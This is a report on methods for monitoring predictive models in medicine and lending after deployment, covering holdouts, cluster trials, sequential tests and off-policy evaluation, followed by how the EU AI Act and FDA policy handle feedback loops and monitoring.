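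When doctors get worse at working without the software, repeating the comparison between their aided and unaided results can make the software seem more helpful. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients without the software and 32% with it, a gain of 4 percentage points. A year later, they still find them in 32% with the software but in only 22% without it. The measured benefit has risen to 10 points, although patients examined with the software are no better off and those examined without it are worse off. To notice the decline, the hospital has to compare the doctors' current unaided results with their earlier unaided results.

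### If the software is always available

One reply is that losing a skill matters little if the tool is reliable and always available. Few accountants can add long columns of figures as quickly as their predecessors did, but their accounts are no worse.

How available the tool has to be depends on the size of the gain and the loss. If it adds g percentage points whenever people use it, and unaided performance falls by l points, the organisation comes out ahead when the share of cases in which people use the tool is above

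l/(g + l)

In the example, g is 4 and l is 6, so the hospital has to use the software in more than 60% of colonoscopies to raise its overall detection rate. If it uses the software in only half, the rate is 27%, lower than before it had the software. If it uses the software in 95%, the rate is 31.5%, and the loss of skill barely lowers it.

Results with the tool often depend on the person's own skill, although this calculation assumes they don't. Suppose the software marks 80% of adenomas and the doctor finds half of the rest, for a total of 90%. If the doctor's skill fades and they find only a quarter of the rest, the total falls to 85%, even if the software works as well as before. The software also can't mark a growth that the doctor doesn't bring into view. The Polish study measured only unaided procedures, so it can't show whether results with the software had also got worse.

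The reply also holds only if the tool stays reliable as patients and equipment change, or at least fails in ways people notice. An outage is obvious, and a hospital can postpone appointments until it ends. But if the software gradually misses more adenomas, somebody has to be able to find the ones it misses. Doctors who have always worked with the software may never have learned how.

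## How to evaluate and monitor a decision process over time

A hospital needs a baseline to notice that its doctors have lost skill or that its software has started to miss more adenomas. The cheapest baseline is the system's own past performance, but this can't show what would have happened without the system. Methods that can show this cost more, take longer or rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

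### Comparing a model with its own past

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, divide monitoring into two parts. Data monitoring checks whether the inputs have changed, such as when patients are older than before. Model monitoring raises an alarm when a performance measure such as the AUC falls too far below its value at validation. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes treating both as statistical tests that compare data from before and after deployment, so that a hospital doesn't react to chance variation. A hospital can check inputs from the first day, but it needs outcomes to check performance, and these are often late, expensive or missing.

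Monitoring only how well a model ranks patients can miss a decline in its calibration. Guan and colleagues cite a study that followed seven models for predicting kidney injury over nine years and found that they kept ranking patients well while their calibration got worse. In a toy simulation in *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026), the AUC, which measures ranking, stays near 0.83 for a year. Over the same year, the average gap between predicted and actual risk grows from 0.02 to 0.12, and the average loss among the worst 5% of errors more than triples. Limits on the risk gap and the loss would have triggered an alarm by month 6, but the simulation was built to illustrate this problem and can't show how often it happens.

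An alarm that responds only to falling accuracy also misses harm that raises accuracy, as at the cancer centre where AUC rose because more patients died. The alarm would go off at the heart clinic, though, where accuracy fell because the treatment worked.

### Keeping some people outside the system

A holdout is a randomly chosen group for whom an organisation doesn't use the system. A bank could send 5% of applicants to loan officers who work without the model, for as long as it uses the model for the rest. Both groups then face the same economy and, apart from chance, differ only in how the bank treats them.

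Suppose 10% of a bank's loans defaulted last year, and 12% of the loans made with the model default this year. If the rate in the holdout is still 10%, the model or the way staff use it is probably responsible. If the holdout rate is also 12%, the cause is more likely unemployment or something else outside the bank. The model also changes who gets a loan, and it could have a low default rate while refusing many good applicants, so the bank should compare profits and repaid loans per applicant too.

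The number of loans needed in each of two equal groups is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two default rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 loans in each group, plus the year's wait for the results. Detecting a rise to 11% takes about 14,700.

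A smaller holdout withholds the model from fewer people, but the evaluation takes longer. With 5% of loans in the holdout, the bank needs about 1,900 loans in it and 35,600 outside it. If the bank makes 20,000 loans a year, that takes almost two years, compared with less than five months for an equal split.

A holdout also costs money if the system works. If the model prevents two defaults per 100 loans, and each default leaves the bank €10,000 worse off than a repaid loan, holding out 1,000 loans a year costs €200,000. In a hospital, patients in the holdout may die who would have lived with the system's help, so a holdout becomes hard to defend once there is strong evidence that the system helps.

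A holdout can't reveal harm that affects both groups equally. If the same staff handle both groups and get worse at working without the system, the system will even seem to help more than before, as in the colonoscopy example.

### Randomising hospitals, branches or teams

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole hospitals, branches or teams to use the model or not, then compare people's outcomes in the two groups. Because doctors in the comparison hospitals don't work with the model, researchers can detect a loss of skill among doctors who do. The trial measures the combined effect of the predictions, staff's responses to them and any change in the staff themselves.

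Such trials have to be larger because people in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes. If each cluster contains m people, and a share ρ of the variation in outcomes lies between clusters, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people. With 200 loans per branch and a ρ of 0.01, that is about three times as many. The bank would need about 11,500 loans, or 58 branches, in each group to detect the rise from 10% to 12%.

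A hospital group that wants the system everywhere can introduce it in stages and randomise the order in which hospitals start. Researchers then compare hospitals that have started with those still waiting. This suits organisations that can't start everywhere at once, and every hospital eventually gets the system. The comparison relies on outside trends affecting early and late starters alike.

When hospitals adopt an AI system in stages, a study can compare those using it with those still waiting only until the last group starts. If four groups start 6, 12, 18 and 24 months into the study, the first group will have used the system for only 18 months when the comparison ends. That is too short to detect a loss of skill that takes doctors two years to develop.

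Long trials that measure real outcomes are uncommon. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 100 commercial AI products for radiology, of which 64% had no peer-reviewed evidence and only a few had shown an effect beyond diagnostic accuracy. In education, according to Liu and colleagues, a six-year randomised trial found that MAAPS, a data-driven protocol for advising students, raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points. A one-year trial could have measured only early signs, such as grades. Because the trial tested the whole advising protocol, its result can't show how much the predictions contributed.

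Without random assignment, even a large change can be hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that jailing before trial fell by 67% after New Jersey introduced algorithmic risk assessment for defendants in 2017. They warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider criminal justice reforms.

### If the model changes before the trial ends

The main objection to long trials is that the organisation may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that planning, enrolment and analysis can take several years, during which patients and treatments change. They conclude that randomised trials are impractical for models that keep evolving.

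Researchers can test the process of using and updating a model instead of testing a single version. For example, they can assign some hospitals to use the model with all its updates and others to use no model. The result applies to the process as a whole, but it doesn't show which version caused most of the benefit or harm. A bank can do the same by maintaining a holdout group that new applicants join under every version of the model.

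A result from an old version may also apply to a new one if the two versions seldom disagree. The developer can run both on the same cases and count how often their recommendations differ. If they agree in 97% of cases, and staff respond to both in the same way, the switch can't change the overall rate of an outcome by more than 3 percentage points. Some results hardly depend on the version. For example, the caseworkers who ignored their tool might well have ignored a better one.

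Evaluators can also compare people just above and just below a cut-off, which doesn't require a trial. If 20% of patients just below the cut-off for a follow-up call return to hospital, but only 16% of those just above it do, the calls probably prevent about four readmissions per 100 such patients. The Wisconsin study of dropout scores made this kind of comparison. According to Liu and colleagues, research on that system suggests weak or no effects, so any benefit to students was probably small.

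Updating the model complicates this method because one patient's outcome can change the next patient's score. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) handles this by assuming that treating one patient can change later patients' scores and treatment, but not how they would fare under a given treatment. The assumption fails if patients compete for beds or if doctors gradually lose skill. The method also gives no information about patients far from the cut-off.

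These replies don't help much if each version changes many decisions and outcomes arrive slowly. A bank that waits two years for outcomes and replaces its model every six months will be on its fifth version when the first results arrive. It will have to rely on early measures, such as a surrogate index, and accept that it doesn't know the long-run effect of its current model.

### Predicting outcomes under a stated treatment

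An ordinary model predicts outcomes under the treatment patients usually get, so its predictions go wrong when treatment changes. A model built for *prediction under intervention* estimates the outcome under a stated treatment. For fast-growing tumours at the cancer centre, it would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without, and both figures would remain correct after the centre changed its policy.

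To monitor such a model, the hospital compares the prediction for each treatment with the outcomes of patients who received it. This can reveal that a treatment has become less effective, but it can also mislead, because patients who get a treatment often differ from those who don't. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and 60% of fit patients and 20% of frail ones survive with or without it. If doctors give it to 80 of 100 fit patients and 20 of 100 frail ones, 52% of treated patients survive, compared with 28% of the others, so the treatment appears to raise survival by 24 percentage points. Researchers can correct for this if the records show who was frail, but not if doctors judged frailty by eye and didn't record it.

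*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) explains that the method needs data on everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, often measured repeatedly, and on when each treatment started and stopped. A hospital that lacks this data could limit its use of ordinary risk models to purposes such as planning care or offering psychological support.

The predictions are hard to check even with good data. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a model whose main tests assumed that its estimates of treatment effects were correct, which makes the tests partly circular. The alternative is to follow patients only while they stay on the stated treatment, and to give extra weight to those who resemble the patients who stopped. This method assumes that enough patients of every kind stay on the treatment, and that there are no unrecorded differences between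 those who stay and those who stop. The researchers' data supported neither assumption.

Randomised trials avoid this problem, and their results can remain useful after a model is replaced. If a trial shows how much a drug lowers risk, a hospital can use that estimate with later models as long as the drug's effect stays the same.

### Recording what people did with each prediction

Most of these methods depend on good records. For each case, an organisation needs to store the prediction, the model version, the recommendation, the person's decision, the treatment or loan that followed, and eventually the outcome. It should also record why people overruled the model. With such records, investigators could have worked out how much of Zillow's loss came from its algorithm and how much from its managers.

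Suppose a hospital's model raises 1,000 alerts a year, and following an alert prevents a serious event in one case out of ten. Staff follow 60% of alerts in the first year and 30% in the second, so the number of events they prevent falls from 60 to 30. The model looks slightly more accurate in the second year, because 30 more of its alerts are followed by the event it predicted. If the hospital logged how staff responded to each alert, it could see that its use of the predictions had got worse.

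Logging is cheap compared with a trial, but it takes staff time and adds to the personal data an organisation must protect. Staff may also tick "followed" out of habit. A log alone can't show whether following an alert helped, because staff may be more likely to follow the alerts that look most serious.

### Looking at the results more than once

Managers want to check outcomes often, but each check is another chance of a false alarm. If a bank tests each month's defaults separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm per test, it has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed.

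Sequential tests let the bank check its results repeatedly. In one simple version, the bank keeps a running score that compares two possible default rates, 10% and 12%. The score starts at 1. Each default multiplies it by 0.12/0.10 = 1.2, and each repaid loan multiplies it by 0.88/0.90, or about 0.978. The bank acts if the score reaches 20. If the true default rate is 10% or less, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the bank checks after every loan.

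The score reaches 20 after about 1,500 loans on average if the true rate is 12%, and after about 170 if it is 20%. The bank can therefore react quickly to a large problem without fixing the sample size in advance. These numbers are lower than the 3,800 loans per group in the earlier example mainly because this test compares one group with a fixed rate of 10%.

With a fixed rate, an economic downturn will also set off the alarm even if the model is harmless. The test's guarantee assumes that borrowers default independently, which they don't in a recession. A sequential test that compares borrowers with a holdout group avoids much of this problem. But no sequential test can shorten the wait for each loan's outcome, so a bank that learns of defaults after a year will still detect problems a year late.

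### Testing whether the model causes the drift

When the data change, it helps to know whether the model caused it. Hardt's comparison of three successive models can show this only if outside conditions stay the same. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a test that changes the predictions on purpose. Their method, CheckerBoard, works as follows:

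1. It divides cases into groups by the value of one feature, and gives every case in a group the same prediction, whatever the model would have predicted.
2. After a set number of cases, it switches the groups' predictions, and it keeps switching them at regular intervals.
3. It checks whether cases of a given type become more or less common depending on the prediction they receive.

Outside changes are unlikely to match the timing of the switches, though they can still hide the model's influence. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method mainly on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. It detected more feedback when the predictions stayed the same for longer between switches, and less when more cases went to an ordinary model. In runs without feedback, it gave false alarms up to 20% of the time. They call this promising, but they had set the significance level at 1%, so a user can't assume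 that a detection is real.

A video platform might tolerate deliberately arbitrary predictions for a while, but a hospital couldn't. The test also measures only which cases arrive. It could show that refusals discourage people from applying for loans, but not that high interest rates cause defaults. To check whether they do, a bank could vary its rates slightly at random among borrowers with the same score and compare how many default.

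### Simulating a policy before using it

A developer can use a simulation to compare policies on an artificial population, which puts nobody at risk and can cover decades in hours. Balcarcel and colleagues cite simulations showing that a model's usefulness depends on staff workflows, timing and resources as well as accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that a widely used sepsis model raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. At that rate, a hospital with 1,000 patients would get alerts for 180 of them. If staff had time to act on only 90, a simulation could reveal the bottleneck before the hospital installed the model.

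A simulation can reveal feedback loops that follow from its rules, but not behaviour that those rules leave out. Lending simulations have reached opposite conclusions about fairness rules because they assumed different responses from borrowers. A developer can check some of these assumptions by comparing the simulation's forecast for the first months of real use with what happens. A good match is weaker evidence about effects that take years to appear.

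### Estimating a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from the records of an old one, as Weber and colleagues' lending method does. It gives each recorded outcome the weight

chance of the recorded action under the new policy / its chance under the old policy

A bank can compare many possible policies this way without trying any of them on real people.

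For a series of decisions, the weights multiply. Suppose a plan decides whether to order stock on each of 20 days. If the logged policy made each choice at random with equal odds, each 20-day record has a (1/2)²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching the whole plan. A company with 10 million records would have about ten that matched, so its estimate would depend almost entirely on luck.

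The method works better when the new policy resembles the old one. If the old policy chose the plan's action 90% of the time at every step, about 12% of records would match. Other versions of the method, which fit a model of how each action affects the next situation, can use records that match only part of the plan, but they give wrong answers if the model is wrong.

To estimate from old records how a new policy would perform, an organisation needs a record of everything that influenced each choice, and it must know or be able to estimate how likely the old policy was to take each action. The old policy must sometimes have taken the action the new one would take in similar cases, which a fixed cut-off prevents where the two policies differ. The organisation also can't learn from old records how people would react to the new policy, for example by applying more often once they heard about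 it.

### What EU law requires

In the European Commission's text of the EU AI Act, paragraph 4 of *Article 15* explicitly addresses feedback loops, but only in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures.

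A fixed model seems to fall outside this rule, even if doctors' responses to it change who lives and dies. It is less clear whether the rule covers a bank that retrains its model once a year and installs it as a new version. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. Under that interpretation, a model whose accuracy holds has had no disruption.

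*Article 72*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. For example, a software company seldom knows what happened to a hospital's patients, so it depends on the hospital to find out.

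The Act's Recital 155 adds that monitoring should, where relevant, cover interactions with other AI systems, which could include cases like the two hospital models that distorted each other's data. But monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement, so the provider may be unable to get some of the records needed to detect runaway feedback in police patrols.

The EU has also postponed the main requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets these dates:

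| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 15 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
| Article 72 | 2 August 2026, the Act's general date, which the amendment did not change |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a template | Due by 2 September 2027 |

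Article 72 already formally applies, but it requires providers to check compliance with rules that don't yet apply. The rules that define which systems are high-risk also start on the later dates, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The amendment also makes the template voluntary.

The high-risk rules cover a system already in use when they start only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore introduce a scoring model in November 2027 and stay outside the rules as long as it didn't significantly change the model's design. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

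### What US medical-device policy requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan to an approved device without a further application, if the device remains safe and effective.

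The FDA published its final, nonbinding guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to specify and validate foreseeable updates in advance, link them to protocols for testing and monitoring, and make the updates exactly as planned. This makes it easier to update a model without a new review each time. It also means the tests chosen for the plan largely determine which problems the manufacturer will find.

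Policy on performance in use is less settled. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that covers AI devices from design to monitoring after sale. The final version was still on the FDA's list of planned publications, and a guide by Chen (2026) still described the guidance as a draft in May. The agency has also asked for public comment on how to measure performance in real use. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the questions cover clinical outcomes, user feedback and monitoring after deployment.

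### Whether the rules would catch a harmful model with good accuracy

These rules would probably not catch the cancer centre's model. It doesn't keep learning, so the EU's feedback-loop duty wouldn't apply. Its AUC rises after deployment, so performance data would look good. If the developer retrained it under a plan authorised by the FDA, the new version would pass any test based on AUC and calibration, and the extra deaths would continue.

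Broader duties could cover the harm. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the FDA's condition that a device remain safe and effective covers more than accuracy. But someone would first have to show that patients were worse off than they would have been without the model, and neither Article 15 nor Article 72 of the Act requires a holdout or any other comparison group.

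A regulator could close much of this gap by requiring monitoring plans to name the outcome that matters, state what the provider will compare it with and say how long the comparison will last. The EU's guidance on monitoring plans and the FDA's final lifecycle guidance are both opportunities to do so. No single method would be enough for every plan, because each misses some failures:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
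|---|---|---|
| Monitoring accuracy and calibration | Predictions that match events less well | Harm that leaves accuracy unchanged or raises it |
| Lasting holdout | Worse outcomes caused by the system | Harm that also reaches the holdout, such as lost skill |
| Cluster trial | Worse outcomes, including those from lost skill | Effects that appear after the trial ends |
| Staggered introduction | Worse outcomes soon after the start | Effects slower than the rollout |
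| Comparison at a cut-off | Harm or benefit to people near the cut-off | Effects on everyone else |
| Prediction under a stated treatment | A treatment that works less well than before | Unrecorded differences between patients |
| Logging | Advice that staff ignore or misuse | Whether following the advice helps |
| Sequential test | A large change in a tracked rate, soon after outcomes arrive | The cause, unless there is a comparison group |
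| Forced predictions | Changes the model causes in which cases arrive | Changes it causes in outcomes |
| Simulation | Possible loops and bottlenecks, before deployment | Behaviour that nobody modelled |
| Off-policy evaluation | A new policy that is worse than the old one, before deployment | Problems in long plans, and people's reactions |
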